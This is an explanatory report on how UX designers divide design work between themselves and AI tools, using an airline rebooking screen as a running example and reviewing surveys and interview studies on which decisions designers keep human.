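# Human judgment in AI-assisted design: what designers say must stay human, and how far the evidence bears them out

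## What does it mean to keep a design decision human?

User experience (UX) designers shape how a digital product works and how it feels to use. They interview users, decide which problem the product should solve, draw and test screens, and hand the result to engineers. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, designers have used generative tools, which produce text, images, interfaces or code from a written request or an example, in all of these jobs. Many now also use AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, using other software, with little supervision. In Nielsen Norman Group's *AI in UX*, an October 2026 survey of 521 UX practitioners, 66% reported using at least one agentic tool at work.

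Designers who use AI tools tend to believe that some decisions must stay with a person, whatever the tools produce. Such a decision is a retained judgment. Testing this belief requires knowing where in a project these decisions fall and what kind of claim designers are making when they say "must".

### A project in four phases

The usual model of a design project is the Double Diamond, which Britain's Design Council launched in 2004. The council's *Framework for Innovation* draws the process as two diamonds side by side. Each diamond widens while the team explores (divergent thinking) and narrows while it commits to something (convergent thinking). The first diamond covers the problem, in the phases discover and define, and the second covers the solution, in the phases develop and deliver. The order is loose, since a late test can show that the team misunderstood the problem and must start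 again.

Suppose an airline wants to improve the app screen it shows passengers whose flight it has cancelled. The current screen offers one replacement flight and a phone number, and the phone line is jammed.

In the discover phase, the team tries to understand the problem before proposing anything. It talks to stranded passengers and gate staff and reads complaints. Software can now hold many of those conversations. With Anthropic Interviewer, a research tool from the company that makes the Claude models, researchers set the questions and goals, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to finish. Claude then talks with each participant in real time, in the participant's own language, and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Afterwards it groups the answers into themes and picks out quotations, while the researchers check and interpret the findings. The tool conducted 80,508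 open-ended interviews in seven days for one study, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. At that scale, the airline could hear from every passenger on a cancelled flight who agreed to talk. But the Design Council describes this phase as both speaking to the people affected and spending time with them, and a chat interview covers only the speaking. It won't reveal that a passenger is holding a toddler and has 4% battery left unless the passenger thinks to mention it.

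In the Define phase, designers turn that material into a statement of what the design should fix. Part of the work is synthesis, turning interviews and comments into findings and recommendations, which a chatbot can draft in a minute. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026), in *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow*, surveyed 443 designers and found that they used general chatbots more than any other AI tools in this phase, including software built for design. The other part is framing, which means deciding which problem to solve, for whom and within what limits. Suppose the interviews turn up three complaints. Passengers can't tell whether the new flight will make their connection, families end up on separate planes, and many people never learned they could ask for a refund. The airline has a fourth problem, the cost of the phone calls. Each of the four leads to a different screen.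 A chatbot can write a clear problem statement for any of them and will recommend one if asked, but its recommendation depends heavily on what somebody has told it about the airline's priorities.

Several new tools for the develop phase, where the team makes and compares possible solutions, appeared in 2026. In March Google relaunched Stitch, which generates app screens from plain language. Banks (2026) explains in *Introducing “vibe design” with Stitch* that a designer can start from a business objective, or from what users should feel, instead of from a wireframe (a bare outline of a screen). Stitch works on several ideas in parallel, generates a plausible next screen when someone clicks a button, and critiques the design. In April Anthropic launched Claude Design, which builds a first version from a description, using the company's own colours, typography and components, and revises it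 in response to comments or adjustments. Anthropic promotes it on the grounds that even experienced designers rarely have time to prototype a dozen directions. Figma, a widely used program in which teams design screens in a shared file, has added an agent to that file. According to heise online's *Figma expands screen design app with AI agent*, the agent adapts layouts, produces variants and makes mass changes, drawing on the team's components and discussions. With these tools, one designer could plausibly make a dozen clickable versions of the rebooking screen in an afternoon.

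In the deliver phase the team tries solutions at small scale, drops the ones that fail and improves the rest. Moving from design to working software now takes fewer steps. Claude Design packages a finished design for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Figma has brought working code onto the design canvas, as The Next Web's *Figma adds code layers to the canvas* (2026) reported. Testing with simulated people is less settled. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written critiques of interfaces, describes UXAgent, which simulates usability tests with AI models in place of participants, and AXNav, which runs accessibility tests by operating assistive technology. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports limited success with simulated users. In one study they covered usability problems unevenly and oversimplified the groups they represented, while a tool that searched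 for software bugs outperformed earlier automatic methods. A simulated passenger might therefore find that the "confirm" button does nothing but miss that an anxious traveller reads "confirm" as giving up the right to a refund. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) describes further training meant to bring agents' scores, and their paths through an interface, closer to those of human users.

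### The decisions designers reserve

The decisions that designers most often want to keep come up at different points of this project, and some come up more than once.

| Decision | Phase | In the rebooking project |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding users | Discover, and again in deliver | What does a stranded parent or a blind passenger need at that moment, and whom has the team not heard from? |
| Framing | Define, and whenever a test reopens the problem | Should the screen get people home, keep families together, explain refunds or cut phone calls? |
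| Evaluative judgment | Develop and deliver | Which of the twelve versions is good enough, and what is wrong with the others? |
| Ethical choice | Any phase, most visibly develop | If a voucher costs the airline less than a refund, does the refund button get equal prominence? |
| Final decision and responsibility for it | Deliver | Who approves the release, and who answers for it when a passenger misses a funeral? |

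Companies that sell the tools describe the division of labour in much the same way. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Design*, promises the user "You're the designer, start to finish", and a sample request there ends with an instruction for Claude to show everything before anything goes out.

The boundary is less clear than the slogan suggests, because tools also supply judgments nobody asked for. Stitch's critiques are evaluative judgments, at least in form. A layout also contains many small decisions. If an agent gives the voucher a large coloured button and the refund a grey link, perhaps because many existing apps look like that, the airline ends up with a deceptive pattern, an interface feature that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, even though no person chose it. To keep the ethical decision human, someone would have to notice that there was a decision, which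 is harder than approving a finished screen.

Teams can also make their judgments in advance. McSaveney (2026), in *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should ask*, notes that Figma users can now give the agent written rules about a design library, the team's stock of approved components. A rule that refunds and vouchers always get buttons of the same size is an ethical choice that people make once and software applies many times. Whether the hundredth screen built under that rule still contains a human decision depends partly on how one defines the term, and designers who say they keep the decision may mean different things.

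### Three meanings of "irreplaceable"

A designer who calls this kind of work irreplaceable may mean that AI cannot do it well, that AI should not do it even if it could, or that designers do not want to give it up. *User Experience Design Professionals' Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 20 UX designers, one of whom combined all three meanings. This designer said that the "creative work that humans enjoy doing should not be replaced by AI", and added that AI draws on the past while human originality looks to the future. In a passage on work that AI cannot replace, the paper also reports several participants' view that people cannot delegate the final decision to AI. Here "cannot" concerns permission, so better models would not change it.

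The claim about ability is the one that tests can settle, at least for a given model on a given date. A fair test for the rebooking project would give the same twelve screens to an AI model and several experienced designers and ask each to pick the best. Real passengers would then rebook on all twelve, and the team would record which versions they finished quickly and without mistakes. The test has to include designers because if they disagree with one another half the time, a model that disagrees with them as often has shown no special weakness. The passengers' results should be the standard, because scoring the model only by its agreement with designers assumes that the designers are right.

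Designers' beliefs about AI's ability are much weaker evidence than such a test, and they go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues' participants spoke more than two years before Claude Design existed. Even then, one of them treated the question as open, saying there would be reason to worry if the technology ever simulated designers' reasoning accurately.

The claim that AI should not decide needs an argument about responsibility. Even if a model picked better rebooking screens than the airline's designers every time, one could hold that a person ought to choose, because a passenger who loses money through a misleading screen is owed an explanation from somebody who understood the choice and can bear its consequences. One could reasonably reply that the airline is responsible to the passenger whoever, or whatever, drew the screen. This suggests that the argument supports having an accountable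 person approve the design more clearly than it supports having a designer choose each button. Test results can't refute a claim of this kind, but facts can still strengthen or weaken it. If the person who approves the screen looks at it for ten seconds and could not have spotted the fault, the approval protects nobody, and the case for requiring it is weaker.

The claim that designers prefer to make a decision themselves needs the least proof. It is true if they say they want to keep the choosing and the drawing, and act accordingly when they are free to, even if a machine does the work equally well. Li and colleagues take this preference seriously, arguing that designers look for enjoyment in the process as well as in the result, and that AI should take the mundane parts so that people can do what matters to them. The evidence for a preference is what designers report and what they do,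 and these may differ. An employer also cannot judge the quality of the work from designers' preferences.

Figures on AI use can fit all three readings at once. In the survey by Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 318 designers used AI in the discover phase, 290 in define, 231 in develop and 182 in deliver. Designers may be guarding the later phases, where they choose and sign off, but they may equally have found the tools for those phases poor. The survey closed in February 2026, before the Stitch relaunch and Claude Design, which address the develop phase. In *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*, a second paper from the same survey, Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026) estimate that adoption among designers of digital interfaces fell from 87.2% in define to 43.9% in develop.

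The answers about barriers lean towards poor tools as the explanation. Low perceived usefulness was the only barrier that differed clearly between designers who did not use AI (40.5%) and those who did (16.4%). Worry about accuracy was about as common in both groups. But this comparison doesn't explain why regular users stop using AI at the deliver phase. The sample is also limited, because the survey spread through the researchers' contacts and online groups, and 47% of respondents were in Iran.

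### Why pay and employment depend on the answer

Designers have usually sold production and judgment as one service. An agency that designs the rebooking screen bills for its hours, which cover drawing, adjusting and preparing files as well as making design choices. Production now has a separate price. Figma's agent began to consume paid credits when it left beta on 6 October 2026, which McSaveney flags for anyone who pays an agency by the hour. A client can compare the cost of the credits with the agency's invoice and ask what the difference pays for.

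If the answer is judgment, then designers' income depends on how much judgment is worth once production is cheap. Judgment may turn out to be what economists call a complement, an input that gains value when another gets cheaper. But the three meanings of "irreplaceable" give an employer different reasons to pay. As long as AI can't choose well among the twelve screens, the airline has a reason to pay someone who can. If AI should not choose, the airline will pay for a person when a law, a contract or its own rules require one, but otherwise it may not. A designer's wish to keep choosing gives the airline no reason to pay unless it fears losing staff.

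Even where the judgment stays human, the work may also need fewer designers. One designer can choose among twelve screens that several designers used to draw. The others keep their jobs only if the airline orders much more design work because it has become cheaper.

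## Which parts of the work do designers say must stay human?

Whether clients will pay for judgment depends partly on which judgments designers say must stay human, and why. Researchers have been asking UX designers about this since 2023, and the answers overlap a good deal: understanding users, having original ideas, judging quality, working with other people and making the final decision. The reasons vary more, and they include all three meanings of "irreplaceable".

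### The 2023 interviews

Li and colleagues interviewed 20 UX designers between April and July 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release, so their results are now dated. They recruited through social media and mailing lists. All 48 people who replied qualified, but only 20 took part. Eleven of the 20 had more than five years' experience, and half worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. During each hour-long call, the interviewee watched four YouTube demonstrations of people using then-current software to make a mobile app screen, draft a design proposal, generate interface components and sort notes from a brainstorm. Five researchers then broke the transcripts into 415 cards, each with a quotation and a one-sentence summary, and sorted the cards into themes.

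They ended up with two lists:

- AI could take over placeholder text for mock-ups, summaries of briefs and technical documents, repetitive components, versions of a screen for different devices, documentation of a design system, rough prototypes, and variations to look at for inspiration.
- AI could not take over communication between the people who have a stake in a product, empathy with users, the design of functions around users' needs, or the jobs of originating ideas and checking what AI produces.

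All 20 designers said that designers have a special empathy for users. One added that a design has to be usable and accessible as well as attractive, and that improving it takes research and tests with real people. Another valued colleagues' ideas even when they were flawed, because a team finds its direction by talking them through. Such discussion takes up much of the job, and the designers complained most often that dealing with managers, engineers, clients and suppliers could take more than half their time.

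The participants who refused to delegate the final decision seemed to do so on principle, but one of them gave reliability as the reason. This designer said that a language model learns to converse and that there may be no verified research behind what it produces. If that is the whole reason, a model that could show sound research for each recommendation would weaken the objection.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that became the model for charts of what people do better and what machines do better. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, explain why automation researchers came to distrust such charts. The charts treat the abilities of both sides as fixed, and they assume that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the job. Shukla and colleagues also cite Lisanne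 Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial plants. People who automate a process leave the operators whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, and those tasks may not make a sensible job. The list of work that AI could not take over may partly consist of such leftovers. It mixes things that software did badly in early 2023 with things that designers would have wanted to keep anyway.

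### Checking, choosing and signing off

Shukla and colleagues also studied what practitioners write outside research studies. They collected more than 120 articles by UX practitioners, along with 62 Reddit posts and 1,575 comments from UX forums, all from the previous three years. The writers overwhelmingly agreed that AI could not fully replace human judgment. Like the 2023 interviewees, they mentioned empathy and originality, but many also wrote about checking AI's output. They argued that somebody has to catch the false statements AI presents confidently, and that people without grounding in UX won't know what to ask for or how to fix the results. Designers also have to defend their decisions to colleagues, which is hard if their only reason is that AI suggested them.

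A better model would not fully answer that argument about defending a decision. A chatbot can write a rationale for any screen, but a designer who doesn't understand the rationale will struggle to defend it when a colleague objects.

Designlab's *AI in UX & Product Design 2026 Survey Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common the doubts about quality are. Designlab, which sells design courses, surveyed more than 200 designers from its own community in late 2025. Nearly half (49.2%) trusted AI-generated designs moderately, while 34.1% trusted them less and 16.7% trusted them more. Of those surveyed, 56.8% worried about AI's effect on design quality, some of them particularly about polished-looking work that hides usability problems. If they are right, AI makes designs easier to produce but harder to judge. Designlab concludes that teams with the same tools will have to set themselves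 apart through product vision, ethics, knowledge of users and taste. Taste here seems to mean evaluative judgment combined with some personal or brand preference.

Some designers decide where to use AI by the stage of the work rather than the type of task. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), Cha, Wieczorek and Wong held online workshops between May and July 2025 with 15 UX practitioners in the United States, Canada and South Korea, who had one to 25 years of experience, and interviewed 14 of them individually. In the workshops, each participant took one of three invented situations, such as a management order to use AI or a client with strict compliance rules, and worked through how a team might discuss, test, choose and adapt a tool. Participants rarely adopted or rejected AI outright. Some used it for early drafts but kept it out of final deliverables.

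On the airline's rebooking screen, that rule would let a tool produce the first dozen layouts as long as a designer makes the one that ships. This may not protect much judgment, because a first draft can settle the framing before anyone has discussed it. If all twelve drafts offer a single replacement flight, the team may polish that idea and never consider the families on separate planes. A senior designer in the workshops described a related problem, in which colleagues accepted AI output as the answer because this felt less political than arguing with each other. The designer thought the arguments were worth having because that was how a team reached a result everyone agreed on.

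Most of these studies rely on what designers report about themselves. For *Understanding Creative Design Practices among Data Artists* (September 2026), Ma, Offenwanger and Hoque also watched people at work. They studied how data artists turn data into expressive images and objects, using 40 published accounts of projects, interviews with seven experienced artists and a design task for eight people. Each of the eight picked one of six public datasets and spent about 20 minutes developing an idea while thinking aloud. They then continued alone and came back later to explain what they had made.

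Seven of the eight designers used a generative model, and none of them let it choose the idea or the final direction. One gave Claude her data, an example chart and a headline, and Claude built a circular chart. She had it correct an error in the categories, then asked for a different type of chart to compare, which she would not have bothered to build herself. She kept the circular one and finished it by hand in Figma. Another designer set up her model to look for blind spots and argue against her, but she made the decisions herself.

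Watching people is better evidence of a boundary than asking them about it, but the study was small and its participants worked under little pressure, with no client, no fixed deadline and no obligation to finish the piece. Four other designers started the task but dropped out for lack of time, and people that busy might well have delegated more. Ma and colleagues also give no clear reason for the boundary. Their interviewees come closest to one when they say they know a piece is finished because it feels right, which one of them called gut feeling. A judgment that designers can't explain is hard to turn into instructions for a machine, but that doesn't make it a good judgment.

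### Originality

Designers were more worried about originality than other creative workers in one British survey. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 81% of designers agreed that AI dulls creativity, against 63% of writers and journalists. DIGIT Lab, a research centre at the University of Exeter, surveyed 500 creative professionals, including graphic, product, fashion, interior, industrial, service, architectural and UX designers. Only 52% of the designers used AI in their work, compared with 94% of all respondents. The survey doesn't show whether designers avoid AI because they distrust it or distrust it because they have used it less. At least one question was also leading. DIGIT Lab put two criticisms into one question by asking whether AI work "often feels homogenised" and connects less well with audiences, and 78% of all respondents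 said yes.

Designers usually argue that AI can only look backwards because it learns from existing work, but people learn from existing work too. Of the 40 project accounts that Ma and colleagues analysed, 27 mention other people's work as a source of ideas, and such work accounted for 71.9% of the occasions when a designer took inspiration from outside the project. One artist used Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as the ground of a piece. A participant in the design task borrowed Keith Haring's style because it would make viewers think of the New York subway.

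Designers and machines both draw on the past, so doing so doesn't separate them. One practitioner quoted by Shukla and colleagues argues that people bring something else to the old material, tracing creativity to life experience. Testing that would require asking judges which designs they find more original without telling them who or what made each one.

### Speaking for users and framing the problem

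*The Augmented Designer* (Aalto University, 2025), by a master's student, summarises interviews with 17 professional designers who work with AI. Framing comes first among the principles they thought AI had left intact. One designer made a point of slowing down to find out what a project is trying to achieve, even if the best solution then differs from the request. The student presents this as a defence against adopting AI for its own sake. For example, if an airline asked for a chatbot on its rebooking page, such a designer might find that passengers mostly need to know whether they will make their connection.

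One interviewee said it falls to designers to speak up for people and nature, because economists won't and engineers may be unable or unwilling to. This argument compares designers with other professions, not with AI. A product manager who cared about users would meet the same need, and perhaps so would an AI agent instructed to raise their interests at every meeting. The interviewee makes a fair case that somebody has to speak for users, but showing that this must be a designer, or a person, takes a further argument.

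These designers also see themselves as translators who get engineers, managers and users to agree on what the problem is. Many participants in the other studies value that kind of work, though sometimes as much for the companionship as for the result. In the workshops that Cha and colleagues ran, one designer said that a human content designer, who writes the words on a screen, was a better colleague than AI "at a human level", a preference that better AI writing wouldn't change.

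There is much less evidence about architects. Dezeen cites a Royal Institute of British Architects survey in which 41% of UK architects used AI on at least the occasional project, and 43% of those were happy with the efficiency gains. Neither figure shows which decisions architects want to keep.

### What workers would refuse to a capable system

Interviews tend to mix doubts about AI's ability with objections to its use. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, their team at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. The researchers asked workers to rate only tasks they knew. For each task, workers were to assume that an AI system could do it completely and rate from 1 to 5 how much they would want it to. If respondents accepted that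 assumption, a low rating should reflect something other than doubt about AI's ability.

Arts, design and media stood out. Workers there gave an average rating above 3, the midpoint, to only 17.1% of their tasks, against 46.1% across all occupations. Four tasks of graphic designers were among the 20 that workers least wanted to hand over:

| Task of graphic designers | Average wish for automation (1 to 5) |
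|---|---|
| Creating designs, concepts and sample layouts | 1.78 |
| Preparing illustrations or rough sketches and revising them with clients or supervisors | 1.71 |
| Reviewing final layouts and suggesting improvements | 1.71 |
| Keying information into a computer to create layouts | 1.67 |

Keying in information is close to clerical work, yet these designers wanted to keep it at least as firmly as the concept. That fits poorly with the common account in which designers keep the judgment and gladly give up the production. Workers can also resist automating tasks that aren't creative. Travel and ticket clerks gave an even lower rating, 1.50, to letting AI trace lost baggage. Across all tasks, workers wanted automation less when they enjoyed a task (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) and when they feared for their jobs (−0.22), though both correlations are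 modest.

Workers also rated how much human involvement each task would need, on what Shao and colleagues call the Human Agency Scale:

- H1: the AI agent does the task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: person and agent work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
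- H5: the agent cannot function unless a person stays involved throughout.

Equal partnership with AI (H3) was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group who mostly chose continuous human involvement (H5). The sample included graphic designers, art directors, video game designers and architects, so none of these groups mostly chose H5. Their position looks more moderate than "must stay human". They don't want to hand over the whole job, but many would share it with AI. Still, in 47.5% of tasks, workers across all occupations wanted more human involvement than the 52 AI experts consulted thought necessary.

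All five levels of the scale describe how much help the AI needs. No level fits a designer who thinks AI could pick the best rebooking screen alone but that a person should pick it anyway. Respondents could tick reasons such as wanting control over high-stakes decisions, but only if they had first answered that the task needed at least moderate collaboration.

The figures for design also come from only ten art directors and ten architects, and a typical task had about eight ratings at most. People differed a great deal over the same task. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that the task itself explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much people wanted automation. A list of tasks that designers want to keep is therefore an average of differing opinions.

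In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate 171 familiar tasks, and used patents to estimate how exposed each task was to AI. The workers rated the more exposed tasks higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks higher on emotional awareness, meeting in person and building relationships. Arts and architecture were among the most exposed fields, and one of the examples is an art director working out a basic layout.

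If the same holds for UX designers, the creative and personal parts of the work, which they often reserve for people, have different prospects of staying human, because inventors are working on the creative part and have paid less attention to the personal part. Patents show what inventors are aiming for, but not how well the products work. Ranjit and colleagues also counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so the contrast may be slight.

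### Which decision, and for which reason

Sorted by decision and by reason, the claims look as follows. Many participants gave several reasons at once, so the sorting takes some interpretation.

| Decision | AI can't do it well | A person should do it | Designers want to do it | Reason unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding users | Li and colleagues: empathy, tests with real people; Shukla and colleagues: empathy, trained research | Aalto University: speaking for users | | |
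| Framing | Aalto University: sense of context | | | Ma and colleagues: choice of idea |
| Original ideas | Li and colleagues; Shukla and colleagues; Dezeen | Shao and colleagues: an art director who would never replace artists | Li and colleagues: enjoyment; Shao and colleagues: concepts and sketches | |
| Evaluative judgment | Shukla and colleagues: catching errors; Designlab: polish that hides faults | Shukla and colleagues: defending a choice | Shao and colleagues: reviewing layouts | Ma and colleagues: choice between prototypes |
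| Ethical choice | | Li and colleagues; Designlab; Aalto University | | |
| Final decision | Li and colleagues: no verified research behind the output | Li and colleagues: nobody can delegate it | | Cha and colleagues: no AI in final deliverables |
| Work between people | Li and colleagues: colleagues' insight | | Cha and colleagues: human company | |

Doubts about AI's ability, which are the claims that better tools could overturn, appear in every row except ethical choice. The ratings from Shao and colleagues are under "want" because respondents had to imagine a capable system, though some may have been thinking about what is right or about their jobs.

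### Where designers disagree

Designers who agree that understanding users is human work can mean different things by it. In 2023, two of the designers Li and colleagues interviewed hoped AI would serve as a synthetic user, a stand-in for real participants, to speed up their projects. Five wanted it to label and group raw material from user studies, the first step of synthesis. By 2025, a product designer in workshops held by Cha and colleagues used AI to transcribe interviews, draw out the insights and write the requirements for engineers, and he feared that this made him easy to replace. For him, the human part of understanding users started once the insights were ready, while a researcher might say that understanding comes from working through the interviews.

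Practitioners also differ on how far AI should be involved in ideas, even when each could truthfully say that people keep the creative work. One of the 2023 interviewees imagined AI as an apprentice that fills in colours and draws lines while people do the creative and complex parts. One practitioner in the Reddit threads treated ChatGPT as a junior UX designer, discussing ideas and data with it as they designed together. One art director surveyed by Shao and colleagues would never let AI brainstorm, having found it bad at the job, but was happy for it to summarise tasks and tighten prose.

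Designers also disagree about authorship, which affects what their final decision means. One interviewee in the study by Li and colleagues compared AI to any other design tool and argued that whoever writes the prompt and oversees the process owns the result. Others wanted to credit the AI's share, and one called ownership a collective matter that includes the AI. On that view, the designer's approval is one contribution among several.

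Designers can be more willing to hand other people's work to AI than their own. The product designer who feared for his own job had also submitted code to his company's product without knowing how to program. He said he needed only an engineer's review, and he expected AI to replace junior engineers within a year. An engineer might answer that the review is the hard part, much as designers do when a product manager generates a screen. Two other participants, however, defended content designers, whose work includes getting the legal text right.

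### Who answers, and what they stand to lose

Nearly all these people volunteered, and most already used AI. All 20 of the designers interviewed in 2023 used ChatGPT regularly, and the 17 designers in the Aalto interviews worked with AI. Cha and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional contacts. Designers who refuse to use AI hardly appear except in other people's accounts. A consultant in the workshops mentioned team members so opposed to it on ethical grounds that managers had to push them to use it. The studies therefore show what people who have accepted AI want to keep human, and designers as a whole would probably want to keep more.

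Articles and forum posts come from people who choose to write in public, and an article about the lasting value of designers also promotes the designer who wrote it. Shukla and colleagues warn that AI may have written some of the material they analyzed, so a few of the passages praising human judgment could be AI-generated.

Designers have a self-interested reason to say that AI can't do their work, since it competes with them, and Li and colleagues noticed that experienced designers were defensive about the idea of being replaced. But employees can also have a motive to sound enthusiastic about AI if they believe, as one researcher in the workshops did, that people who don't use it will be replaced by people who do. Shao and colleagues caution that some workers may have held back honest answers because they feared for their jobs or suspected surveillance. Three of the five workshop groups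 were made up of colleagues from the same organisation, and people are careful in front of colleagues. The individual interviews afterwards were meant to let them speak more freely.

How much a designer's self-interest matters depends on the reason they give. It most weakens claims about ability, because the speaker has a stake in the answer and a fair test would be better evidence anyway. An argument that a person ought to decide can be sound even if the person making it benefits, so it should be judged on its merits. When designers state preferences, self-interest is part of what they are reporting. A graphic designer who gives concept work a 1 may love it, worry about losing income, or both, and an employer can't tell which from an average of 1.78.

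## Do designers keep in practice what they say they keep?

Ratings and interviews don't make clear to an employer why designers hold on to a decision. What happens in practice is a second source of evidence, and it can contradict what designers say in two ways. Designers may use AI for decisions they say they reserve for themselves, or an employer may give those decisions to software regardless. Surveys mainly address the first possibility, and a study of a Japanese advertising company addresses the second.

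### Where designers use AI

Respondents to Nielsen Norman Group's October 2026 survey used AI most for desk work, such as writing code and looking up existing research, and least for work with users. Almost all of them (96%) used a general chatbot and 65% used AI features in their design software, but only 34% used AI features in research or analytics tools. This pattern fits the claim that understanding users takes a person, but it is weaker support than it looks, because designers can work with users without AI and still leave much of the understanding to it. For example, a designer might interview six stranded passengers in person and then ask a chatbot what they need.

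Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami tied their questions to a particular job by asking about each designer's most recent project. Their comparison of roles covers 337 of their 443 respondents, from 40 countries and regions: 119 product designers, 119 industrial designers and 99 designers of digital interfaces (UX/UI designers). The title "product designer" is ambiguous, and 59% of those in the sample worked on digital projects. The paper's counts give these shares of each group using AI:

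| Role | Discover | Define | Develop | Deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product designers | 77% | 74% | 64% | 54% |
| Industrial designers | 66% | 55% | 48% | 33% |
| UX/UI designers | 79% | 76% | 46% | 43% |

AI use falls from phase to phase in every group, but among UX/UI designers it drops sharply at one step, between defining the problem and developing solutions. The table, which describes the groups themselves, shows a drop of 30 points there. The drop is larger in Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's statistical model, from 87.2% to 43.9%, compared with 85.5% to 72.7% for product designers and 58.7% to 45.4% for industrial designers. The model estimates the chance that one typical designer uses AI, and these estimates lie further from 50% than the group averages because each group includes people who use AI everywhere and people who never use it. The evidence that the roles follow different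 paths is modest (p = 0.041, just under the usual threshold of 0.05).

Part of the decline may come from the questionnaire. Each phase opened by asking whether the designer had used AI, and a "yes" led to nine more questions, so a tired respondent had a reason to say "no" by the third phase. That would lower the later figures for everyone, but it doesn't easily explain why reported AI use fell so much faster among UX/UI designers at that one step.

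### Defining the problem with a chatbot

These figures fit poorly with the claim that framing stays human. Designers in the Aalto University interviews put framing first among the principles that AI had left intact, but three-quarters of the UX/UI designers in this survey used AI in the phase where teams frame the problem. All 75 of them named ChatGPT.

But the survey recorded which tools people used, not what they asked for, and a chatbot can take part in framing to very different degrees. On the airline's rebooking project, a designer might:

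- ask ChatGPT to tidy the wording of a problem statement that the team has already agreed on
- ask it to attack that statement or suggest alternatives
- paste in 400 complaints and ask for the main themes
- ask which problem the airline should solve, and accept the answer.

The software clearly makes the decision only in the last case. When it tidies or raises objections, the team still decides, and hearing objections may help the team frame the problem better.

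It is hardest to judge whether designers keep the framing when they ask an AI for themes. Passengers who never learned that they could ask for a refund won't have complained about it, so refunds may not appear among the themes. A designer who then picks the most urgent theme has made a real choice, but from a list that lacks one of the airline's four problems. An experienced designer might notice the gap, though a tired one summarising the complaints by hand might also miss it. The designer keeps the framing only by adding something from outside the list, such as a conversation with a passenger or a suspicion about who doesn't complain.

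The studies that Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami review suggest that designers sometimes keep what they say they keep and sometimes don't. In one, AI helped 20 novice designers most with ideas and with defining the problem, while people still led the evaluation. In another, 20 experienced industrial designers felt pushed to work faster and saw a risk that the software would end up making minor choices for them. Accepting even a few suggestions about which users to mention, or what counts as success, can shift how a designer frames the problem.

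On this evidence, most UX/UI designers no longer frame problems without AI. The narrower claim that a person still makes the final decision on the framing could well be true, but a survey of tool use can't confirm it. Researchers would need to know whether designers had a view before they asked the chatbot and how often they rejected its answer.

There is a little more evidence about evaluative judgment. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, summarises a survey by Jaime Rivera and Marianna Russi of Universidad Nacional de Colombia, who questioned 217 designers in 43 countries in February and March 2026. Of these, 71% reported spending significantly more time evaluating, filtering and curating AI output than creating original work, as did 91% of advanced users. Yet 60% still called AI an "assistant" rather than a "collaborator". These designers have kept the judging,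 at least in the sense that they spend much of their time on it. The figures don't measure how carefully they judge, and a designer with forty generated screens to review may give each a few seconds.

### A company where software scores the designs

Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, describe a workplace that is close to the reverse of the usual account, in which AI generates and people choose. They studied a Japanese company that designs online advertisements and had used software they call AdScoreAI (a pseudonym) since 2020. In September and October 2024 they interviewed 12 of its graphic designers for a little over an hour each. They also spoke to three managers and watched designers at work. Every interviewee had worked there for at least two years.

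AdScoreAI evaluates ads but does not create them. A designer uploads an image or video, and the model returns a single score predicting how well the ad would perform with its intended audience and placement. The score combines measures such as how many people click on the ad and how many then do what the advertiser wants. The developers trained the 2024 version on about 100,000 ads and their results. The screen shows the designer's score next to that of the benchmark, the best-performing ad currently running in the project. Company rules require a new design to beat the benchmark's score. Designers call this a "win", and after a "loss" they must revise the design until it wins.

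Designers still have a say, because they can reject a winning ad that they don't think is good enough. But under the basic rule, they can't submit a losing one. No other designer reviews the work before it goes to the sales department. Each designer typically completes about nine designs a day, which leaves little time to reconsider a winning one.

The score also reversed the order in which designers worked. Before, they imagined the finished ad, then made a draft and refined it to match. Now they upload several candidates at each step, compare the scores with the benchmark and carry the best one forward, so the ad emerges from these selections. One designer described starting without imagining the goal. Another was confused at first because the scores favoured a completely different direction from the one they had planned. In Double Diamond terms, the software now does much of the narrowing,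 while the designers supply the alternatives.

Ogawa and colleagues identify two main ways designers came to terms with this. Some adapted to the reversed order and stopped choosing by personal preference because, as one put it, choosing that way defeated the purpose of using the AI. Another had worried about no longer being able to make the designs they wanted, but had learned to make them within the system.

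Others left effectiveness to the score and judged the look of the ad themselves. One accepted the software's choices and then made slight adjustments. Another said that AI could guarantee a certain level of effectiveness but that the visual quality depended on the designer's skill.

The designers interviewed also described more mundane tactics. One borrowed elements from the benchmark ad, and the score rose. Two treated the benchmark as a pass mark and stopped caring how far they exceeded it, one because of time pressure and the other after noticing that a very high score didn't seem to bring better results. One admitted to using tricks that had little to do with design quality when a deadline was close. Ten of the 12 complained about the time they spent on minor adjustments just to win.

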